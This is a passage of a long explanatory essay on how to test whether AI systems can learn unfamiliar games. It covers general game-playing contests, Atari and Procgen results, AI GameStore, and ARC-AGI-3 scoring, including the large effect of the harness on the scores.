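1. A central computer sends each program its role, the rules and two time limits, for example 90 seconds to prepare and 30 seconds for each move.
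2. The programs analyse the game until the preparation clock runs out.
3. On each turn, the central computer reports everyone's last moves and collects the next ones. If a program is late, the computer picks a legal move for it.
4. When the game ends under the rules, the computer works out the scores.

In the first contest, the programs did not receive the name of the game or the identity of their opponents. The games included three-player Chinese Checkers, a variant of Othello, and a race in which the players moved simultaneously.

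### How CadiaPlayer plays an unfamiliar game

The first winners used the search-eval architecture, but their programs had to construct their own evaluation functions from the rules. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, did not use an evaluation function. *Simulation-Based Approach to General Game Playing* (Finnsson and Björnsson, 2008) describes how it chose moves by simulating games, a technique that had recently become popular in computer Go. CadiaPlayer won the contest in 2007, 2008 and 2012.

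In the simplest version of the technique, the program picks one of its legal moves and finishes the game with random legal moves for all the players, using the rules to work out each new position. It credits the final score to the move it started with. It repeats this until its time runs out, then plays the move with the highest average score.

Tic-tac-toe shows why random games can help a program choose moves. If both sides play at random, the first player wins about 69% of games after opening in the centre, 61% after opening in a corner and 54% after opening on an edge. A program that knows only the rules and simulates random games will therefore find that the centre is a good square, without being told how many lines cross there.

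Purely random play has an obvious flaw. A move may win against nearly every reply and lose to one, and a random opponent will usually miss that one. CadiaPlayer therefore remembered the positions near the start of its simulations and chose moves in them by a rule called UCT. In a position *s*, it picked the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where *Q* is the average score after that move so far, *N(s)* is the number of visits to the position, *N(s,a)* is the number of times it has tried the move, and *C* determines how much it explores. Suppose it has simulated 60 games from some position and *C* is 40:

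| Move | Times tried | Average score | Bonus for exploring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| B | 15 | 50 | 20.9 | 70.9 |
| C | 5 | 40 | 36.2 | 76.2 |

The program tries C next, despite its poor average, because five games are little evidence. If that game scores zero, C's total drops to about 66 and the program goes back to A. The program uses the same rule to pick the opponents' moves from their point of view, so the simulated opponent gradually finds the one good reply.

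Later versions chose moves in the simulations less randomly. *CadiaPlayer* (Finnsson and Björnsson, 2010) describes several techniques the program uses to learn, during the match, which moves to prefer in its simulations. One of them averages each move's results across all positions, so that the program tries moves that often help more frequently.

### What a win shows, and what the rules are worth

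CadiaPlayer's programmers wrote nothing about the particular games it would meet. Its success is therefore developer-aware generalization in Chollet's sense, and it supports a limited claim to generality that no single trained instance of AlphaZero can support. The claim is limited to a class of games, which in the early contests had finitely many positions, and every player knew everything about the current one. CadiaPlayer also started almost from nothing in every match. Pell had expected programs that learned and analysed to gain an advantage, but in *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* he also warned that a naive but fast program might outplay more sophisticated ones. The warning was a good one, though "naive" is a little harsh for CadiaPlayer.

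A contest only ranks the programs that enter it, so a weak program can win if the others are weaker. According to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition*, each program in 2007 was scheduled to play about 80 matches, and the winner could then play an exhibition match against a person. One exhibition match doesn't establish a human baseline, so for E an auditor would want to know how ordinary people do at the same games after the same preparation.

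The contest's largest omission is that it doesn't test whether a program can discover the rules, because it gives each program complete and exact ones. Simulation depends on such rules, and people rarely have them outside games. *DiG-bench* (2026) measures how much knowing the rules helps a modern language model, using 70 games whose rules the player has to discover. Google's Gemini beat 18 of them in the normal test and 69 when the researchers told it the rules. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, some after more than an hour of continuous play. This shows that people can beat the games, but not that a typical person would beat 69 of them, or even 18.

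The last contest to use Stanford's rule language took place in 2016. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (Sacré, 2025) reports that a successor contest began in 2022 using Ludii, whose language describes games in larger, more readable units.

### Video games, and the 57 Atari games

The General Video Game AI contest (GVGAI) applied the same idea to small arcade games. Entrants submitted a controller, a program that presses the buttons, and the organisers ran it on games that, as Sacré explains, were unknown to the entrants. In the main version of the contest, controllers received a simulator of the game instead of written rules and had 40 milliseconds to choose each action. The simulator provided less information than written rules would have, but a controller could still use it to see the consequences of any action it had time to try before choosing one, much as CadiaPlayer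 did.

Researchers have more often measured breadth with a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, and reports of the results can mislead. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so no network learned more than one, though the name suggests a single agent. On the slowest game it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or more than forty years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The human benchmark came from a tester with about two hours of practice. Agent57 is evidence for a technique claim, that one learning method works on many games without redesign.

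Training one network to play all 57 games is harder, because what it learns for one game can interfere with what it learned for another. In 2018 another DeepMind team trained a single network on the whole set, and its median score was slightly above the human benchmark. By the usual measure that result is far less impressive than Agent57's, but it supports a stronger claim about the system. Still, the team tested the network only on games it had practised. If E's company reports results on 57 games, an auditor should ask how many networks produced them and whether any game was new to the network that played it.

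### CoinRun and Procgen

In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much training an agent needed to handle even new levels of the same game. In their game, CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and a program generates as many levels as the researchers want. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on the familiar levels than on the new ones, and a smaller gap remained even at 16,000.

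The team followed this with Procgen, a set of 16 such games, and found that in some of them agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. An agent trained on fewer levels could look skilled while relying partly on memory of particular levels. These results come from the learning methods and network sizes of 2018 and 2019, and even then larger networks narrowed the gap.

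Procgen varies the layout and appearance of the levels but keeps each game's rules. An agent that does as well on unseen levels as on its training levels has therefore learned one game properly, after training on thousands of levels, but this is only weak evidence of how it would do at a different game. The auditor can use the same design on E's home game to find out, with little effort, whether E depends on particular positions.

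### The proposal for novel games

In their 2025 proposal, Ying and colleagues asked for games whose rules, objects or goals are unknown to the player at the start, or change during play. The player has to work out how the game behaves by experimenting, and so build what they call a world model, an internal representation that predicts what actions will do. They set three main requirements:

- The structure of the game must be new, so that neither an old strategy nor an online walkthrough will solve it.
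- Average people must be able to learn it.
- The games must differ from one another in what they demand, for example physical reasoning in one and guessing other players' intentions in another.

They also wanted researchers to measure learning as well as final skill, for example by varying the number of attempts allowed and comparing how quickly people and machines improve. They cited earlier work by Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, who gave people and programs small video games without instructions. People generally learned a new game within minutes and explored the parts of the screen that mattered, while a standard deep-learning agent wandered over much more of it. The Tsividis group's own program, which formed explicit theories of how objects behave, explored in a more organised way than that agent.

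A game stops being new once systems have practised it or their developers have studied it. The proposal therefore calls for a process that keeps producing games, possibly with a language model writing them and people checking that they are playable. This is similar to Pell's generator, but Pell thought it hardly mattered to a program whether a game was dull, whereas the proposal requires games that people find intuitive.

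### AI GameStore

In *AI GAMESTORE* (February 2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues built a first version of such a process. They collected the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, 7,500 entries in all, and added 500 independent games from the Steam store. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to identify which of these could work as short JavaScript games that had a score and needed little specialised knowledge, leaving 100 games.

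Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game from a description. The researchers played the results and told the model what to fix, spending about half an hour per game. They published ten of the games and kept ninety private. An auditor might question this procedure because Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the seven models that later took the test. This probably didn't help it much, but E's company should not help choose the games used to test E.

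The human baseline came from 106 people recruited online. Each played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes each, with no second session. Roughly ten people played each game, and the median of their scores counts as 100 for that game.

Language models are too slow to play in real time, so the harness paused the game after every second of play. At each pause, the model received the game's description, recent screenshots and its own notes, and returned key presses for each fifth of the next second. It did this 120 times, to match the two minutes people had. Many models took at least twenty minutes of real time to play those two minutes.

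For each game, the researchers converted the model's raw score as follows:

$$\text{normalised score} = \text{clip}\left(100 \times \frac{\text{raw score}}{\text{human median}},\ 1,\ 10000\right)$$

The clip raises scores below 1 to 1 and lowers scores above 10,000 to 10,000. The final figure is the geometric mean over all the games, which stops a few huge scores from dominating it.

| Model | Score (human median = 100) | 95% interval |
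|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 | 5.9–11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 | 5.5–10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.4–10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 | 5.1–9.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 4.4–8.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 | 4.3–7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.7 | 3.4–6.4 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top six means little. The headline figure of about 8% of human level also depends partly on the floor applied to low scores. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games, and on most of the others they reached 10 to 30% of the human median. A model that scores 20 on 65 games and 0 on the other 35 has a geometric mean of about 7, because the clip raises each zero to 1. With a floor of 0.1, the same play would score about 3. The models score well below people with either floor.

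The models scored similarly on games with little time pressure, so slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap. They did worst on games that called for memory, planning or working out hidden rules. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the game forbids. People made the same mistake at first but then stopped. In a game based on Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally or away from the target.

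The harness may matter too. On the ten public games, Claude Code (Anthropic's software for running its models as agents) with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5, against 5.9 for Opus 4.5 in the ordinary harness. Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger software, but the model also changed. With only ten games, the interval for the lower score runs from 2 to 17, so the comparison is weak evidence.

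The test falls short of the 2025 proposal in two ways. A single two-minute episode can't show how a player improves over an hour, so a slow starter that learns well gets no credit. Only three of the hundred games mainly test the ability to work out hidden rules, and none mainly tests memory. The test mostly measures how quickly a player picks up a casual game. Companies have since released newer versions of the leading models, so the scores are no substitute for testing GPT-6 Astra.

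### The Gardner test

Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a return to something like the Stanford contest, with the rules in ordinary English. The test is named after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for the magazine. A system learns the rules of a strategy game only when play begins and must then play well without human help. It fails if it breaks a rule even once. Candidate games include Connect Four, Hex and Gardner's variations on tic-tac-toe, such as the one in which three in a row loses.

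Writing the rules in English widens the range of games, since nobody has to translate the rules into logic first. It also requires a skill that CadiaPlayer never needed, which is working out what an ambiguous sentence means. Failing a system for a single illegal move is harder to defend, because strong human chess players occasionally make illegal moves and no one concludes that they lack general intelligence. Counting illegal moves and comparing the count with a human baseline would be more informative. The auditor would also have to check the harness, because software that rejects illegal moves and asks the system to try again can hide these errors.

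A language model could also translate the English rules into a program and then choose moves by random simulation, as CadiaPlayer did. This should count as a pass if the model does it unprompted, but as a much weaker result if E's engineers built the simulator into the harness.

Connect Four, Hex and reverse tic-tac-toe are poor choices for testing a system on unfamiliar games. The first two have large literatures, and a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of reverse tic-tac-toe too.

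### Human taste and familiar games

Games designed for people may partly measure how well a system fits human taste. Legg and Hutter's formula would give most such games very little weight. There is good evidence that people's speed at new games depends on familiar things in them. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley redrew a simple platform game so that its ladders, keys and enemies were no longer recognisable. People finished the original in about two minutes but needed more than twenty for the redrawn version.

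Ying and colleagues accept that they are testing human-like intelligence. They argue that people design games as small versions of real activities, so a system that could learn every game people might invent and enjoy would have the abilities that human life requires. Their argument may hold for all conceivable games, but their hundred are casual games that phone users liked and that a language model classified as playable in a few minutes. Few are stories, simulations or real-time strategy games.

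How much the objection matters depends on the claim. E's company says E can master other tasks, and people are the usual standard for that, so failure at games that ordinary people pick up in two minutes counts against the claim. But if a company claimed only that its system could learn unfamiliar problems in chemistry, a low score at bubble-shooting games would be nearly irrelevant.

A new game may also closely resemble something in the training data. In AI GameStore, 25 people compared the ten public games with their originals and rated the similarity of the mechanics at 86 out of 100, against 17 for unrelated games. This similarity helps the test represent real games but makes it a weaker test of novelty, because a model trained on a guide to Angry Birds already has a rough strategy for a game like it. The exact levels and controls were new, though, and the human players had presumably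 encountered similar games too. AI GameStore acknowledges that no benchmark can rule out all transfer from related games.

Resemblance inflates scores, so it can't explain away a low one. It becomes a serious problem when a system does well. *Game2Player* (2026) shows how large the effect of practice on other games can be. Its researchers trained two small models on gameplay, and both gained more than 20 points on a benchmark called GameWorld, which shares no games or tasks with the training set. The better of the two got 53% of the way through the tasks on average and completed 29%. (GameWorld's human scores are no help in judging this, since they come from two computer science graduate students, according to *VISTA* (2026).)

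A general learner should carry skill over from old games to new ones, as people do all the time. But on Chollet's account, practice on the old games is experience and has to be included in the calculation, so E's company should disclose which games E trained on and for how long. The auditor can limit the rest of the problem by waiting until the company has handed over a fixed version of E, then commissioning the ten games from designers who have never worked with the company.

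## ARC-AGI-3 and the question of what the surrounding software contributes

ARC-AGI-3 is close to a set of games commissioned from outside designers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, built 135 games for it and keeps 110 of them private. On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between the two runs was the harness, the software surrounding the model. If E's company announced a score of 99.9%, an auditor would need to know where the extra 37 points came from before crediting them to the "reasoning core".

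### How the puzzle versions wore out

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes on ARC-AGI-2.

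Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and the foundation keeps the official test puzzles private. Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for about five years. The winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Ordinary language models did poorly even as they grew larger. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, were the first to make substantial progress, in late 2024.

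Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. By December 2025 ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for a system that Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls software like Poetiq's a refinement loop. For each puzzle, it has a model propose a solution, then repeatedly collects feedback and asks for a better one. A year after those results, four teams in the annual contest passed 85%, and the winner reached 91.25%.

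Much smaller systems scored too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a model of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so they don't rank the systems. Still, a tiny model that presumably does little except ARC puzzles came close to the score of Opus 4.5, which can also write software, so an auditor can't infer much about a system's breadth from such a score.

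Private puzzles also turned out to be a weaker safeguard than they seemed. A company can have a model write similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. Once millions of practice puzzles cover most of the space that the private ones come from, the private ones are no longer new to the model, even though nobody has leaked them. The foundation believes this happened to both puzzle tests with the leading reasoning models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

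The foundation's published evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours that ARC assigns to the numbers in its grids, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and treated 6 as magenta, as ARC does. ARC material was therefore almost certainly in Gemini's training data, which would be hard to avoid because the public puzzles are all over the internet. The line doesn't show that Google generated practice puzzles, or how many points the exposure added to Gemini's score.

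### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though some games allow only a few of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so slow thinking carries no penalty. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to find that out by trying things.

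Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers could not use letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys and flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". They could rely only on basic knowledge that people share, such as that objects persist, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. Rachit Dubey's redrawn platform game took people ten times as long as the original, which suggests that these restrictions remove much of the advantage people have in ordinary video games.

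The foundation also checked that the games differ from each other, using program length much as Chollet's definition of intelligence does. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Automated players then pressed buttons at random, up to a million times, to find levels that anyone could win by luck. The foundation wanted random play to beat a level at most once in 10,000 tries, though it tolerated lucky wins on tutorial levels. Random play beats the first level of one published game about once in 355 tries.

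| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Shows people and developers the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official scores for commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The annual contest |

The public games are easier, and the foundation deliberately made the private ones different so that practice on the public set would help less. Commercial models run on their makers' computers, so officially testing them means sending the semi-private games to their makers. The foundation acknowledges that this creates a small risk of leakage, which also applies to Astra's scores.

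### Human testers

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions with no instructions about any game. Ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Many of the games had six or more people finish them.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person can finish each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it (with an even number of people, the higher of the middle two counts). People who gave up are left out, so on the hardest levels an AI is compared with the more able or more persistent testers.

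OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring rules would lead to a similar figure, because nearly half of those who finish a level do worse than the baseline, and those who drop out score nothing on the later levels, which count most. E's company could truthfully say that a score of 60% on the public games beats the average person, even though that score is far below the foundation's standard.

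### The scoring rule

The score for one level depends on *h*, the number of actions in the human baseline, and *a*, the number the AI took:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 25%. If the AI takes 100, the score is 1%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. In official runs, though, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, to save money. It would stop the slower AI after 50 actions and give it zero, so the lowest possible score for a finished level is 4%.

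The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from swamping everything else. (The foundation describes the highest possible level score as 115%, but its formula squares the limit, which gives 132%.) Later levels count more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so an invented run might look like this:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Points for the game |
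|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |
| **Game** | | | | | **15.0** |

The AI finished three of the five levels and scored 15%. A further rule caps its score for the game at the combined weight of the levels it finished, here 6/15 or 40%, however quickly it played them. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all the games.

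A single score therefore doesn't distinguish failing to finish levels from finishing them inefficiently. A score of 62.7% could come from a system that finishes every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that plays perfectly on some levels and never finishes the others. E's company should publish its score for each level.

The rule counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time and run any code it has access to without lowering its score. The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 to $16 a game, plus $5 for each game they solved. The rule also ignores what a system learned before the test, which Chollet's formula puts in the denominator. The foundation relies on the novelty of the games to keep this prior learning from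 affecting the results.

### Scores in 2026

At the launch in March, the best model scored half a percent. By December, three models had passed 95%, though only with one of the two harnesses.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
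| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures are less certain because they come from a short news report by Faisal. A press release from the Austrian group behind the winning contest entry, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms Faisal's account of the contest and the 4 December results date, but does not cover the commercial models. Faisal also gets at least one date wrong, putting the contest's 90 paper submissions in 2024 instead of 2025. The December figures are plausible next to September's, but anyone who needs them for a decision should check them with ARC Prize.

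ARC Prize adds that Astra took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. If that figure covers every level, it must come from the runs with the Provider Adapter harness, since a player that good would score above 90%. The foundation also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the model "a meaningful step change" in a comment printed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But the foundation did not endorse OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

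### What differs between the harnesses

Both harnesses let a model play the same games with the same actions. They differ in what the model can remember from one move to the next.

A reasoning model writes out private reasoning before each reply. The Standard harness discards that reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model chose to put in its reply. According to OpenAI, the harness also showed GPT-5.6 Sol a record of its past moves but dropped the oldest part once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds about forty frames.

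The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker supplies. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines it as preserving the reasoning state and compacting longer conversations. The model's private reasoning goes back to it with the next request, in a form that outsiders cannot read. Compaction means that when the conversation gets too long, the software summarises it instead of cutting off the beginning.

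Suppose a model spends eleven moves learning that a door opens only after the player has touched a blue tile twice. On move twelve, with the Provider Adapter harness, it still has its whole chain of thought, including the ideas it tried and rejected. With the Standard harness, it has the recent frames and whatever it wrote down. If it wrote "touch blue tile" and left out "twice", it may have to discover the rule again.

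OpenAI measured the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness. When OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had started from an earlier study in which the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation identified three recurring errors to explain why both models scored below 1%. OpenAI saw similar confusion in Sol's play but traced much of it to the discarded memory. Anyone who reads a model's reasoning for mistakes should therefore first check what the harness kept in the model's memory.

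ARC Prize's tests of Astra varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it replies. Costs here are to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
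| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the Standard harness, more thinking greatly improves the score. It also lowers the cost, because the model gets through the games in fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter harness, more thinking makes hardly any difference. A natural explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the game again each time, and longer thinking partly makes up for that.

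TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports the most surprising result. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard one. Since there was no private reasoning to preserve, that part of the adapter can't explain the gap. Perhaps the longer record of the game, with its summaries, accounts for most of it. Astra may also reason in its visible reply when private reasoning is off. A run with only one of the two features switched on would help settle this, but OpenAI's score for Sol is for both together.

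As TNW concludes from the result, the surrounding software counted for more than the reasoning setting. But it would be wrong to conclude that the software counted for more than the model, because nearly the same features took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, and on the easier public games. A weaker model with good memory and a strong model with poor memory both fall well short of a strong model with good memory. There is no obvious way to divide the credit between model and software, just as there was none when Lenat split the credit 60/40 with Eurisko.

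A smaller concern is which score to use as the headline. OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort, and TNW reports that the published version gave 99.99%. The scores with the Provider Adapter harness are close enough that the differences may be noise, so choosing the best one did little harm here. It could matter a lot on a test where scores vary more, so an auditor of E should choose the setting before testing.

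### A harness built on three games

The foundation's case against harnesses rests partly on an experiment it ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that let the model write code to search the record of its past moves and frames. With it, a leading model finished all three practice games in about as many actions as people need.

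On the full set, the harness's effect varied widely by game. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 with no harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The foundation concludes that a specially engineered harness does not carry over from games its builders have seen to games they haven't.

The example doesn't support that conclusion, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three practice games. By the foundation's account, both were new to the Duke team. The team's harness worked almost perfectly on one and failed on the other, and two games are too few to show which outcome was more common. If anything, the 97.1% is evidence for the harness. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send moves correctly, so the format did not cause its zero on TR87 without the harness.

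The idea behind the Duke harness has since gained recognition. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, the first-named author of the Duke team's paper, and co-authors won first place in the 2026 contest's paper track for giving a model a complete history of what it saw and did and letting it search that history with code.

### Whose intelligence is in the harness?

In *ARC-AGI-3* the foundation says it wants to measure the intelligence of AI systems, not the human intelligence that went into designing them for its test. To make the point, it released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human solutions. Most harnesses are much less crude, but a builder who has played the games can still tell the model to look for an object it controls, or supply a tool that compares two frames. Either kind of help does some of the work that the test is meant to measure. People who take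 the test at the testing centre get no hints or tools.

Human testers do keep their memories, however. A tester's score would be a poor measure of her intelligence if she had to forget her reasoning after each move. OpenAI makes roughly this complaint, in engineering terms. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Neither setting is specific to coloured grids. On this view, a general way of storing and summarising the past is part of the system, just as memory is part of a person.

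The comparison with a person is imperfect because the Standard harness allows notes, which makes the model more like a tester with a bad memory and a notebook. A model that chooses well what to write down has shown some understanding of the game. Claude Fable 5.2 apparently reached 81.2% that way.

The foundation's original rules also had a weakness. They excluded harnesses but allowed anything a company ran behind its own API (the interface through which outsiders send requests to a model), because a tester can't see what happens there. If OpenAI had applied both memory settings automatically to every request, the official score would have included them. The line between model and harness therefore depends partly on whose computer runs the code. The foundation expected useful techniques to move from harnesses into models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside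 technique for getting GPT-3 to reason in steps and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

According to TNW, the foundation will now publish both scores side by side, which is sensible because they are relevant to different claims. If E's company says that the version of E that customers receive can learn new games, the relevant score is the one with the company's own memory features. If it says that the "reasoning core" is responsible, the auditor also needs the score without those features.

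### Fixing the harness before the games arrive

Neither score shows whether a harness contains its builders' knowledge of the games. To find that out, the auditor can again commission games after the company has handed over E, with some additions:

1. The company hands over the harness along with the model, and any later change to either voids the test.
2. Some of the new games should demand things that no public game does.
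3. The auditor runs E's model with its own harness and with a plain one, and does the same with another company's model. This shows whether the harness helps any competent model or only E's.
4. The auditor repeats the comparison on a task that isn't a game, such as learning to use an unfamiliar piece of software without a manual.

The two views of harnesses predict different results:

| Tasks | Gain if the harness holds its builders' solutions | Gain if it is general memory |
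|---|---|---|
| Games the builders studied | Large | Large |
| New games in the same format | Small | Large |
| A new kind of task | None | Large |

Real harnesses will often fall in between. For instance, one that prompts the model to test every key once would help with most new games but almost nothing else.

The annual contest covers the middle row because its entries are tested on hidden games. Tufa Labs won in 2026 with a score of 72.56%, and second place was 1.4 points behind, according to the Austrian press release. A system can evidently do well on unfamiliar games even if its makers finished it beforehand. ARC Prize describes Tufa's entry at the halfway stage as a small open-source model that plays by writing and running code. But the teams built their entries for ARC-AGI-3, so the bottom row remains untested. The foundation would classify the entries as systems prepared for its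 format.

The Provider Adapter harness has a better claim to generality, since OpenAI was already using those memory settings in other products. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate score for Astra with its memory. Some other high scores are harder to interpret. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own toolkit, while the official score is 30.16%. The higher score means little without knowing which games the company used and whether its engineers had seen them, because the foundation's replay program, which has no intelligence, scores slightly higher on the public games.

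Freezing the harness doesn't stop a company from training its model on thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games, which would inflate the score even with a plain harness. The foundation counts this as overfitting too, but a tester with only black-box access can't detect it reliably and would need the training records.

### Pokémon

The 2025 Pokémon runs were the most public demonstration of what a tailored harness can do. Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red in February, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the game's eight badges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May, using a harness built by an independent engineer. The harness read the game's memory and gave the model a text map showing where it could walk. It also had separate helpers for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles.

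He changed the harness during the first run, which took about 800 hours. He left it unchanged during a second run, which took about half as long. But he had settled on that version only after watching the model play the whole game, so the second run doesn't meet the condition proposed above. He also warned against comparing Gemini with Claude, because the two models had different tools and information.

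A text map is arguably fair compensation for a model's poor vision, but a helper for boulder puzzles comes closer to solving them for the model. Results with either tool are weak evidence about how well a model learns unfamiliar games, because Pokémon gives its goals in plain English and the internet has many guides to it.

By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a harness that supplied only pictures. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI attributes the contrast to the discarded memory, and its experiment on the public games partly supports that. But with its memory restored, Sol still scored 38.3%, less than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Familiarity with Pokémon probably accounts for part of the difference. OpenAI also mentions that Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended.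 That is better evidence of learning, although the game is a sequel and that data could have included a great deal about the original.

### What ARC-AGI-4 would test

According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. Case and Danger likewise describe it as a test of open-ended innovation.

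Scoring new ideas will be harder than scoring ARC-AGI-3, where a program can check whether the player has won and count the moves. Someone will have to decide which ideas count as new and whether they are any good. The dispute over harnesses may also get worse. Software that has a model produce ten thousand ideas and keeps the best one may look inventive, but if people wrote the selection rule, some of the invention is theirs.

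## Changing the rules or the opponent in a game the system plays well

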